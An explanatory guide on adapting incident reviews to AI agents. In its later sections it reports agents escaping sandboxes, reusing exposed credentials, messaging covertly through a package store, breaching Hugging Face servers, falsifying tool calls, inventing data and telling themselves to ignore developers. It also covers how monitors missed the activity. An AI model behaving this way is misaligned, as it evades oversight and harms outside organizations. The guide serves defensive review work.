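# Integrating AI agents into organizational incident reviews

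## What an incident review is and what changes when an AI agent is involved

An incident review is the structured inquiry an organization holds after an incident, an event in which one of its systems caused unintended harm or disruption. The review records what happened, why, and what the organization will change. Software companies usually call it a postmortem.

Some of these reviews now involve AI agents. An agent is an AI model together with the software, instructions and tools that let it take actions over many steps, so it can run commands, edit code or change records as well as answer questions. Sometimes those actions do damage, as when a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a software company. Reviewers investigate such events with methods developed for human operators and conventional software, and several of those methods rely on assumptions that don't hold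 for agents.

### An ordinary review

Cloudflare delivers and protects other companies' websites. On November 18, 2025, a large share of its traffic failed for about three hours. Cloudflare (2025) published its review the same day.

The review's timeline starts at 11:05 UTC, when engineers changed the permissions on a database. Within half an hour, visitors to customers' sites were seeing error pages, and an automated test caught the problem at 11:31. The team then spent a good while wrongly suspecting an attack, because the network kept recovering and failing again, and Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, happened to go down as well. The failures were intermittent because a database query was rebuilding a configuration file every five minutes, and at first only some of the database servers produced a bad copy. By 13:37 the engineers were confident that the file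 was the trigger. They had a good version out across the network at 14:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

The review also sets out contributing factors, conditions without which the incident would have been less likely or less harmful. The permissions change exposed extra tables to the query that built the file for Cloudflare's bot detector. The query had no filter to leave those tables out, so the file filled up with duplicate rows. The software reading the file allowed 200 entries, against about 60 in normal use, and crashed because its code had no way to handle more than the limit. The network also sent each new file to every machine within minutes, because a bot detector has to keep up with new bots.

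The last part of a review is the list of corrective actions, which are changes meant to stop an incident recurring or to limit its harm. Each has an owner and a deadline. Cloudflare listed four, including checking its own configuration files as strictly as it checks input from users and adding more switches that turn a feature off everywhere at once. The public list gives no owners or dates. Google's *Example Postmortem*, a teaching document about an invented outage of a Shakespeare search engine, is closer to what a team needs for follow-up. Each of its nine action items has a named owner and a status. One calls for regression tests, which engineers build from a past incident and run again after each relevant change.

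### Why reviews avoid blame and single causes

In a blameless review, people look for the conditions that made an action seem reasonable rather than for someone to punish. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in the company's book on running large services, traces the practice to aviation and healthcare.

Aviation was the first field to set up incident reporting. In December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance, descended too early on the way into Dulles Airport and hit a mountaintop in Virginia, killing everyone aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same crash on the same approach. That was a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. United warned its own pilots, but there was no channel for passing the warning to other airlines. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* traces the national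 reporting system, which opened in April 1976, to these events. Pilots and controllers report in confidence and get protection from discipline. NASA runs the system because the Federal Aviation Administration can punish pilots and expected that pilots would not trust it with their mistakes. The method for finding out why people acted as they did is to "simply ask the participants".

Medicine took longer to look beyond individual error. Before the Institute of Medicine published *To Err Is Human* in 1999, most hospital investigations focused on individuals and their mistakes, according to *VA's Approach to Patient Safety*, from the VA National Center for Patient Safety. The center, part of the US veterans' health system, adopted a blameless approach from aviation and nuclear power that still allows discipline for intentionally unsafe acts.

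In software, the engineer John Allspaw did much to spread the idea. *Learning from Failure at Etsy*, a post on his blog Kitchen Soap, gives a practical reason for it: engineers who expect a reprimand leave out the details that would explain the failure, and then somebody else repeats it. Etsy, an online marketplace, asked its engineers what they did, saw, expected and had assumed.

Allspaw also introduced software engineers to *How Complex Systems Fail*, a paper by the physician Richard Cook, which he called required reading in a 2009 Kitchen Soap post of the same name. The paper argues against the idea of a root cause, a single underlying fault that explains an accident. Complex systems have many layers of defense, Cook argues, so an accident requires several small faults, each necessary but sufficient only in combination. Picking one as "the" cause therefore satisfies a need to blame something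 and tells engineers little about the system. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (Wong and Pawlicki, 2025) calls the habit of settling on one cause or a handful "root cause seduction." Google still writes "root cause(s)" in its definition of a postmortem, but the label probably matters less than whether reviewers stop looking too soon.

Incident investigations often stop too soon. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* found a median of two contributing factors per healthcare investigation, and 23 percent of the investigations identified none. Changing the method does not guarantee better remedies either. The National Health Service in England has replaced root cause analysis with reviews of the whole system, and Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking*, compared seven reports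 of each kind from one mental health trust. The newer reports scored higher for quality, but most of the recommendations in both sets were administrative controls, such as reminders and revised procedures, which the researchers rank as the least effective category. This evidence is limited, since all fourteen reports came from one trust.

### The parts of an agent and who controls them

"The agent did it" is a poor description of a cause because an agent has several parts, owned by different organizations. *Trustworthy agents*, by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, divides an agent into the model, the harness, the tools and the environment. It notes that even a well-trained model can fail because of a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool.

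The model is the trained network that produces text and proposes actions. Its vendor, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, chooses the training data and methods. If the vendor keeps the model closed, nobody else can retrain it.

The harness is the software around the model that feeds it information, runs its tool calls and enforces approvals. A tool call is a request by the model to act on another system, for instance to change a database. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* treats the configuration that lets an agent keep track of its work over a long task as part of the harness. The product vendor, the company that sells the finished agent, usually writes the harness and the main system prompt, which contains the standing instructions the model receives in every run.

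The deployer is the organization that uses the agent in its own work. It writes the task and often adds standing instructions. It also decides which tools to connect and what the agent's accounts have permission to read, change or delete. These decisions can matter as much as anything in the model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions an agent with remote access to a user's machine that made unintended changes and left the computer unusable. It also describes a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because its harness does not pass on all the error messages, a cause that a reviewer who looked only at the model would miss.

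Which party owns which part of the system varies from case to case. A deployer that builds its own agent on a vendor's model owns the harness and the whole system prompt, while a model vendor that sells its own coding agent is also the product vendor. The AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 prominent agents, found that 23 were fully closed source at the product level, so a deployer often cannot read the harness it depends on.

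### Three roles an agent can have in a failure

An agent can be the actor in an incident, meaning that it took the harmful action itself. tianpan.co's *The Postmortem Template With No Row for the Model's Inference*, a practitioner's blog post, describes an operations agent that read the runbook for a stuck queue, matched the symptoms to a different problem and ran the recovery script for that problem, which caused an outage. The reviewer recorded the root cause as "The runbook for queue-stuck recovery was incorrect", although the runbook was fine. The review form had no place for a wrong inference, so the team wrote action items about wording.

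An agent can also write code or make a configuration change that fails later, perhaps weeks after the run that produced it. There may be no agent running when the failure happens, and the outage looks like any other software fault. Agents play this role more often as the volume of generated code grows. *AI in SRE*, an account of reliability engineering at Google by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, reports that organizations are aiming for up to four times the output and that line-by-line human review cannot keep pace.

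Finally, an agent can investigate the incident and write the review. Google's engineers have an agent that can file action items in the issue tracker, assign them to people and export the finished postmortem. Another Google agent, AI Operator, responds to production alerts. It fixes minor incidents by itself but needs human approval for critical operations.

One agent may hold all three roles. It could write a change that fails, attempt a repair that makes things worse, and then draft the account of what went wrong. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, predicts that agents on call will meet a problem too complex for them and aggravate it, leaving people to untangle the original fault and the repairs together. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that Google requires strict isolation between the agent that writes code and the agent that tests or reviews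 it, so that the same bias does not affect both. The rule applies to code, but the reasoning fits incident reviews at least as well, since an investigator that shares the biases of the agent that wrote the change may overlook the mistake it is looking for.

### Assumptions that agents break

Ordinary reviews rely on five assumptions that are roughly true of people and conventional software.

| Assumption in an ordinary review | What differs with an agent | Consequence for the review |
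|---|---|---|
| The same input gives the same action. | Output can vary from run to run. | Reviewers need repeated runs and a failure rate, because one clean rerun proves little. |
| The actor remembers the event and learns from the meeting. | A new run starts from whatever the harness loads. | Evidence has to come from records, and a lesson takes hold only when someone changes a part of the agent or its surroundings. |
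| Actors fail one at a time. | Many copies share a model and a configuration. | Reviewers must ask where else the same setup is running. |
| The actor's explanation is usable testimony. | The explanation may be fluent and false. | Reviewers should treat it as a hypothesis to test. |
| The organization controls the conditions of the work. | Vendors control the model and often the harness. | Each fix needs an owner who is able to make it, sometimes at another company. |

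An agent's behavior can vary between runs, so rerunning it, the most natural check, is less reliable. In the stuck-queue outage, the same prompt had handled the previous hundred incidents correctly. If an agent takes a harmful action in one run out of a hundred, and the runs are independent, ten reruns will all come out clean about 90 percent of the time. A reviewer would need roughly 300 reruns to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the failure at least once. This variation is also a problem for Cook's account of causes. If several conditions were jointly sufficient for a failure, restoring them all should reproduce it, but with an agent it may not. The looser definition of a contributing factor, a condition that made the incident more likely or more harmful, fits these cases better.

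Blameless review depends heavily on participants' testimony, and therefore on their memory. Allspaw wrote that Etsy's engineers were "the most expert in their own error". An agent brought into a review meeting is normally a new run with no memory of the earlier one. It reads the transcript, which records the earlier run's inputs, reasoning text, tool calls and results. Some products save notes between runs, so a lesson can carry over, but only as text that the harness loads next time.

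The argument against blame changes too. Google's chapter says that "You can't 'fix' people" but can fix the systems around them, whereas engineers can change an agent directly by rewriting its instructions or replacing its model. An agent also has no job to lose, so protecting it from punishment will not make it more candid. The people who chose the agent, gave it access or approved its plan still need that protection if reviewers want to hear from them. The tianpan.co post compares writing "AI failure" in a review to writing "computer broke" in 1995. Like "human error", the label can end the inquiry too early.

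A failure in one agent may also affect others that share its model. When one engineer misreads a dashboard, her colleagues may well read it correctly, but copies of an agent with the same model, prompt and tools are not independent in this way. Ezell and colleagues recount how, in May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The AI Agent Index found that most agents rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. This finding doesn't show that products built on the same family fail in the same way, but the shared dependence is a reason for caution about using a second copy as a safeguard. Wong and Pawlicki describe a similar problem with people. A clinic can add a second physicist to check each treatment plan, but if both are rushed, both may miss the same item.

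Reviewers of human error also rely, usually without noticing, on their ability to imagine themselves in a colleague's place. Hochstein doubts that this works for agents. His example is a security incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which agents pursued their goals by exploiting previously unknown software flaws to get past internal security. A teammate who did that would seem unreasonable. A reviewer who asks only what a sensible engineer would have been thinking may therefore arrive at a plausible explanation that has little to do with what happened during the agent's run.

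An incident review can achieve less when another company controls the model, even if the review's analysis is right. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues note that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suggested that several changes, each beneficial on its own, may together have caused the problem. A customer could have written instructions against flattery or stopped using the model, but could not have inspected or reversed the training changes.

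## Decide what to review and who takes part

Cloudflare could easily decide to review its November outage because visitors to its customers' sites were seeing error pages. The decision is harder with an agent, which can finish its task without disrupting anything a dashboard measures and still do something nobody allowed. An organization that opens reviews only for outages, data loss and complaints will learn about that behavior late, and possibly from somebody else.

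### Triggers that don't depend on an outage

In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of misbehavior by its models. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe one model that searched public code repositories for exposed API keys, the passwords programs use to reach a service. It also tried disposable email accounts, and when it could not get the earnings data it needed, it made the data up. During training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to conceal mistakes and invented missing historical figures. Agents told to use only local files put a workbook on public hosting services so that other agents could fetch it. In the summaries that carry its work forward, an unreleased model told itself to ignore messages from developers.

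Most of this would probably never set off an uptime alarm, so a team that wants to catch it has to write down in advance which behaviors should trigger a review.

| Behavior | Condition that opens a review |
|---|---|
| Crossing a boundary | The agent reaches a system, network or file outside its task, or tries to and fails. |
| Using credentials it was not given | The agent uses a key, token or account that its operator did not issue for the task, even one that anybody could find online. |
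| Reporting its own work falsely | The agent's account contradicts the record, for example by citing tests it never ran or data it invented. |
| Unsanctioned contact between agents | An agent leaves messages for another run, or takes instructions from one, through a channel that nobody set up for the purpose. |

None of these conditions mentions harm, because lists based on kinds of harm miss some incidents. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that in early September outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German software wiki. OpenAI then acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed this. The European code of practice that OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident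 and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a wiki full of agents' posts fits neither category cleanly. An internal list with the same two categories would have the same gap.

### Who raises the alarm, and what false alarms cost

Automated monitors miss many incidents that people notice. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. People, mostly engineers and customers, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7 percent in other cloud services. The researchers give two likely reasons for the difference: nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools built for other kinds of service.

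That figure doesn't measure how often people catch an agent overstepping. The data predate today's agents, and about half of the severe incidents that the researchers classified were degraded performance, while another third were failed deployments. The category closest to agent misbehavior is wrong output with no error message, which users often reported. This is a fair argument for letting any employee or customer ask for a review. Naming the team that receives these requests also helps, since 14.3 percent of the incidents raised by people had to move between teams.

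Adding monitors also adds false alarms. Chen and colleagues found that 11.0 percent of the AI incidents raised by monitors were false alarms, compared with 3.8 percent for other services. The proportion can be much higher when the behavior is rare. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent tasks a day and ten of them involve a real boundary crossing. If its monitor catches nine of the ten but also flags 1 percent of the harmless runs, staff would receive about 1,000 false alerts a day along with nine real ones, and they would soon stop reading them closely.

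An alert should therefore start a quick check, and only a confirmed or unexplained trigger should start a review. *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI's documentation for the alerts it offers to business customers, similarly describes a flag as a reason to look at the agent's actions, not as proof that the agent disobeyed. The person responsible for the task is supposed to compare what the agent did with the work they intended. A deployer can route these alerts into its own review process, but they can't be its only source, because the monitoring can miss problems and doesn't cover every way of calling the models. It also runs after the fact, so the action may be complete before the alert arrives.

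### Near misses and severity

Fields with a long history of dangerous accidents collect near misses systematically. AI has no widely adopted equivalent, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). Published definitions of an AI incident, including the legal ones, differ on whether a near miss counts, but an organization can start reviewing its own near misses before that is settled.

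Treating an agent's blocked attempt as proof that the control works is risky, because many more runs may try the same thing. On May 8, 2026, an agent in training at OpenAI tried to reach the internet through an internal service and failed. By May 26, other agents had succeeded through the same service.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one response to early signs, involving a different model. The company paused internal access to a long-running model after it behaved in ways that earlier tests had not caught. Staff turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring of whole runs before they restored limited access.

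Teams usually grade severity by damage, but the damage an agent does is partly luck. A stray credential may open nothing or may open a production database. It makes more sense to grade an event by what the agent reached and what it could have done there. A deployer could start with three levels:

- At the lowest level are single attempts that a control stopped and false reports that somebody caught before relying on them. Staff log these and look through them weekly.
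- An event moves up a level if the agent got past a control or used a credential nobody had issued to it, or if a low-level event keeps recurring. It then needs an owner and a review within days.
- The highest level is for access to another organization's systems, for control over the agent's own permissions or monitoring, and for unsanctioned contact that is still going on. Somebody should be paged, and the work should stop while they look.

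The rule about recurrence matters because teams can neglect incidents with low severity ratings. At Microsoft, low-severity incidents took the longest to resolve because teams left them alone. Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether repeats of one failure are one incident or many. For internal purposes, a team can group the repeats under one review and count the runs, so that people can see if the number is growing.

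### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Most of what the public knows about the weeks before the break-in comes from OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26. The agents were working on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. They ran in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated, and left each other messages in Artifactory, a store of software packages that was one of the few services they could reach.

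The first message dates from May 12, when an agent in a training run asked for a file missing from its task. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, as well as instances of internet access that the rules did not allow. That met two of the conditions in the table above. A review at this point would have required only a rule that such sightings be reported and a named person to report them to. But the system was still running, and the team's observation did not reach the people who would need it in July.

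On June 27 a security monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning of the internal network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and worked out that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. They may have reasoned, sensibly, that signs of hacking are expected in an evaluation of whether models can hack. A useful trigger would have opened a review as soon as an agent made any move against the infrastructure around the program it was given to attack. The person on call would then not have had to make that judgment alone. Agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the day before the alert, and responders did not find evidence of this until July.

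Late on July 4 the agents' heavy use of Artifactory knocked it offline. Responders opened a security incident the next day and found the administrator-level compromise. They revoked credentials, blocked the route they knew about, rebuilt the service and reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. Evaluations resumed on July 7, and by July 8 agents had internet access again and had built a new message board. The server repair looks competent, but the leaders in charge did not know about the earlier message board or what it meant. A required search for earlier reports about the same service would have helped, since it should have turned up the sightings from May and June. It would also have helped to require that, before a restart, somebody explain what the agents were doing as well as close the hole they used.

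A breach at any outside service that an organization's agents have accessed is a reasonable trigger for a review. During the breach of Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13, agents ran their own commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Agents had used exposed Hugging Face credentials as early as May. OpenAI has found no link between that activity and the July breach, but if a review had recorded the activity, the announcement might have prompted OpenAI staff to check their own agents.

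OpenAI made the connection only after a separate attack on its own infrastructure set off an alert on July 19. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents could read 956 secrets stored inside OpenAI, including credentials belonging to its security monitoring tool. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored outside the company, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on July 21. It reported that the family of research models had been shut down by July 23, but then found one more copy running and stopped it on July 29.

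Better detection alone would not have fixed this, because people saw the behavior in May and a tool caught it in June, and the work carried on both times. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' chain of thought, the reasoning text they write before acting, would have paged security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate is plausible but probably too favorable, since the company tuned its monitors with hindsight to recognize this kind of behavior. The technical report acknowledges that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response," while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, uses the stronger "should have."

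### OpenAI's new escalation rules

OpenAI already had a plan for AI safety incidents, described in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Under the plan, OpenAI accepts reports from employees and monitors, sorts them by severity, and holds a retrospective "if needed." The changes OpenAI set out in August give it less discretion over several of these decisions.

The new protocol will require escalation for certain behaviors, such as attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorized coordination between agents or runs, and getting past another company's security controls. Each severity level will have its own response. OpenAI will specify which teams must join the response, so that security staff do not handle a case without people who study model behavior. It will also decide who has the authority to pause the work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart, the last of which would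 have mattered most on July 7.

The most concrete change is a time limit. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page somebody at any hour. If the people paged can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This reverses the default on June 27, when the run continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. OpenAI is also working on automatic shutdown in case nobody answers the page.

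Such a rule depends on accurate alerts. If most severe alerts turn out to be false, responders will feel pressure to dismiss them quickly, and half an hour is not long to read the records of hundreds of agents. A deployer that copies the rule should probably apply it to a short list of triggers and record every dismissal and the reason for it, so that later reviewers can check how often staff were wrong.

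In September OpenAI added a way to contest decisions not to disclose an incident. Fried and Sabin report that any employee may flag a suspected case, and that those who think an incident should be disclosed but are overruled can take it to senior leadership. An analyst quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) called the process a step in the right direction but noted that it "remains internal and voluntary."

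### The missing account of staff decisions

Critics think the published account focuses on the wrong actors. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) counts 64 days between the first internal sighting and the final shutdown. It argues that investigators should start from managers' decisions, because starting from the model's behavior risks producing a defense for the company.

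The technical report partly supports this complaint. It follows the agents' actions almost to the minute in places, yet it covers the June 27 decision in one sentence and gives no reason for it. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups that studied the agents' behavior, could not fill this gap because their remit covered only July 7 to July 13 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI has said that it is still reviewing how its own processes shaped the response.

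OpenAI has to understand why its agents acted this way if it is to change them, so Nguyen and colleagues go further than they need to when they treat model behavior as a distraction. But reviewers also need to know what the on-call staff saw on June 27, what they believed the evaluation allowed, and whether they thought they had the authority to stop it. Blameless review exists to get honest answers to such questions. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. Whatever the reasons for the firings, colleagues who saw them may now be slower to speak up.

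### Who should take part

The July 5 response also shows why it matters who takes part in a review, because responders treated the agents' activity as a server compromise. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it at first understood even the later breach mainly as a security issue. A review of an agent's behavior needs at least five kinds of knowledge.

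The agent's operator, the person who set the task or runs the service, knows what the agent was supposed to do. At OpenAI, the evaluation's operators could have told responders that no model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93 percent were among those 198.

The person who owns the agent's permissions can explain what its accounts could reach and why. This is often someone in another department who approved the access months earlier. Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one Artifactory credential, and only someone with authority over that arrangement could end it.

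At least one participant must be able to read agent transcripts. They are long, and the important step may be a single odd tool call among hundreds of routine ones. In July the agents hid messages in folder names, which someone checking only file contents would have missed. That participant should also know the harness well enough to tell what the agent could see at each step.

Security staff can contain the problem and check whether the same activity appears elsewhere. They are also most likely to remember a similar alert from last month.

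The vendor contact can answer questions that the deployer cannot, such as whether the model changed recently or whether other customers have reported the same behavior. Vendors also have a stake in what the review finds, since a finding about loose permissions suits them better than one about the model. It makes sense for the deployer to ask them factual questions but draw its own conclusions.

Whoever made the decisions under review should be there too, along with the person who first noticed something wrong. Two people may be enough for a low-severity event. In a small company, one person may be both operator and permission owner. Somebody else should then lead the discussion, because the person who granted the access will be asked whether it was too broad.

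## Preserve and check the record of what the agent did

Whoever opens a review should save the evidence before calling the first meeting. An engineer can still explain her thinking a week later, but an agent's run leaves only files, and routine restarts, updates and clean-up jobs can destroy some of them within days.

### What to save

Ezell and colleagues sort the information investigators need into three kinds. Activity logs hold everything that went into and came out of the model and the other parts of the agent, so they show what the agent saw and did. System documentation and access, including version numbers, change logs and settings, show which agent it was and whether reviewers can run it again. Tool information shows what the agent was able to affect, including what each tool allowed, how the agent got access to it, and what state the tool was in before and after.

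| Record to save | Question it answers | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript, with tool results and any reasoning text | What did the agent see and do? | The product deletes old sessions, or a restart cuts the file short. |
| System prompt, task and rule files as they stood | What had people told the agent to do? | Somebody edits the file, often as the first fix. |
| Exact model and harness versions | Which agent was this? | The vendor updates them automatically. |
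| Sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how much output varies | Can reviewers repeat the run under the same conditions? | The harness never wrote them down. |
| Tool definitions | What had the agent read about each tool? | The tool's maintainer rewrites the description. |
| Permissions and credentials in force | What could the agent reach? | Responders revoke them to contain the damage. |
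| Approvals, with the text that the approver saw | What did a person agree to? | The dialog closes and only the "yes" remains. |
| Logs from the systems the agent acted on | What happened there? | A rebuild or a restored backup overwrites them. |

Ezell and colleagues also match each record to the causes it can reveal. Most records show how people built the agent or what situation it was in. Only a few records help identify mistakes in how the agent handled that situation. These are mainly its reasoning text, its responses and actions, and details such as timestamps. A company that saved the prompts and settings but lost the transcript could work out how it had set the agent up, but probably not where the run went wrong. The researchers want separate logs for the harness as well, so that a reviewer can notice if an error message never reached the model.

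Several of these records disappear when responders revoke credentials and rebuild servers. Responders have to do this work, but they can usually take a few minutes to copy the records first. For example, on July 5, three days before the Hugging Face intrusion began, OpenAI preserved the storage of its compromised package store before bringing a rebuilt one online.

### Trace formats and marks on code

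OpenTelemetry is an open standard that many companies already use to record how requests move through their software. Its conventions for generative AI give common names to the steps of an agent's run, such as a model call or a tool execution. This shared format makes it easier to match an agent's actions with database and network logs. But the conventions make it optional to record the text of prompts, instructions and responses, which can be sensitive and very long. A team that accepts the defaults may find during its first review that it has a timeline of the agent's steps but none of this text. The conventions were still under development in 2025, so teams should note which version they use.

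Code is a harder case. If a change that an agent wrote fails weeks later, reviewers have to trace the faulty line back to the run that produced it. Version control records who committed the line, but that is often the developer whose account the agent was using. Some coding agents list themselves as co-author in the commit message. Teams would do better to require the model version and a run identifier there too. A developer can delete these notes, and merging several commits into one can drop them, so a missing note doesn't prove that a person wrote the code. Giving the agent its own account on the code host is more reliable because the host itself then records the account.

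### How long to keep it, and who can read it

An identifier in a commit message is of little use if the transcript has expired. Deployers shouldn't count on the vendor for a copy. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI both offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a newer product that combines zero retention with automated monitoring for misuse. Even with this monitoring, a customer with zero retention should assume that its own copy of a transcript is the only one.

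Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it when an investigation needs more time. They suggest longer periods for agents that can do more damage, such as those that can make purchases through a user's account. The EU's AI Act sets a minimum of six months for the logs of systems it classes as high-risk. For a coding agent, it is sensible to base the period on how long its mistakes take to surface. If a team typically finds bugs three months after a release but keeps transcripts for only 30 days, it will have deleted the relevant transcripts before it finds most of the bugs.

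Keeping transcripts longer increases privacy and security risks, because they contain customers' personal data, private messages and passwords. Ezell and colleagues propose using anonymized user identifiers in stored logs and redacted versions of the logs in incident reports. Careless redaction can remove evidence, but replacing each secret with a consistent label, such as "key A", lets reviewers see that the same key appeared in two places.

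The agents should not be able to read the archive. On July 19, agents from a different OpenAI model found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package store, and used them to regain administrator access. An evidence archive of the incident would have held much the same material.

### Why a transcript needs checking

Even a complete transcript records only the agent's side of events. It contains the command the agent issued and the text that came back, but the effect on a database or a customer's account is recorded elsewhere, if at all. The agent's closing summary is even weaker evidence, because the model may have misunderstood what it did. An agent that can run commands on the machine where its transcript is stored may also be able to change the transcript.

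Reviewers need at least one record that the agent could not alter. The best candidates are logs that the affected system writes itself and immediately sends to an account the agent cannot use. Each agent should have its own credential so that reviewers can tell from the logs which agent took each action. Whoever collects the files should also record a checksum for each one, a short value computed from its contents, so that reviewers can detect later edits.

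Separate records can also connect events that look unrelated. Besides the matching credentials, Hugging Face's investigation of its breach had found the hostname of OpenAI's package store and the same outside storage account that OpenAI's agents had used. The match is convincing because each company had collected its evidence without knowing what the other would find.

### How METR and Redwood tested their evidence

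The outside investigators of that incident received far more material than they could read, and had to establish how complete it was and whether it was true. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' main message board. The board held more than 70,000 messages and files, spread over 1.2 million entries because agents had cut the files into fragments. The investigators left most of the reading to AI agents, which made errors.

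On their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, most of the activity seemed to be missing from the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the analysis and estimated that the investigators had roughly 30 percent of the activity. The set was probably also unrepresentative, since a search for signs of an attack favors the agents that attacked most. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a much simpler search for any transcript from the evaluation that mentioned the message board. This search returned 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had.

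They then drew 100 messages at random, excluding files, and looked for the action that had written each one. They found it for 93. They attributed six more to agents in the set without finding the exact action, often because that part of the transcript was missing, and could not attribute the last one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95 percent of the board's activity, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90 percent of it. However, finding 93 out of 100 is compatible with the transcripts capturing anywhere from about 86 to 97 percent.

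The message board record may also have been altered. By July 19, agents had enough control over the server to edit or delete messages, and OpenAI did not copy the board until July 20. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try this earlier and fail, and thought it unlikely that anyone had altered the board much. But they had no transcripts from the agents that took over the server, so they could not rule it out.

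The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, giving only approximate start and end times. The investigators looked for moments when an agent happened to see the clock, for instance in the output of a command that prints the date, and estimated the times in between. When they hid known times and tried to predict them, the median error was about 12 seconds and the largest was about nine hours. The known times tend to cluster, which makes this test easier than it should be. OpenAI also retrieved the true times of 20 actions. The ten times based on the agent seeing the clock were right to within seconds, and the ten estimated times were right to within a few minutes. That is accurate enough for a daily chronology, but it may not show which of two agents acted first. A deployer can avoid this work by logging a time for every action.

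At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contained falsified tool calls, in which the transcript did not match what the machine had done. In one case an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded result was "SPOOFTEST". All the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. Their automated search missed some, so they expect the true number to be somewhat higher, and they could have missed subtler falsification altogether. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer that they wrongly expected to read their transcripts, and they showed little interest in deceiving people.

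OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, is more reassuring. It says that models tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and logs, but that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues likewise found many attempts to rewrite earlier parts of a transcript and none that succeeded. The falsified tool calls are harder to reconcile with OpenAI's statement, because they appear in the transcripts OpenAI handed over. If the monitors read those transcripts, some of what they read was false. OpenAI's graders and monitors may instead read a different log, or OpenAI may not have counted small tests as having an effect.

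Few deployers will encounter agents this determined. These agents ran with reduced safeguards, and some had budgets large enough to work for days. Still, a deployer can easily ask a vendor which machine writes each log and whether the agent can run commands on that machine.

### Searching for further cases

Once reviewers have confirmed a failure, they need to check whether it also happened in runs that nobody looked at. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes such a search. After OpenAI disclosed its incident on July 21, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet from a test environment that should have been sealed. Anthropic began on July 23 and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude got into real organizations' systems. It notified the organizations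 on July 27. Neither of the two it managed to reach had noticed Claude's access.

Anthropic said in September that the AI agent it had relied on for the search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. These transcripts included a fourth incident, from January. The omission came to light in August, when staff were assembling transcripts for METR.

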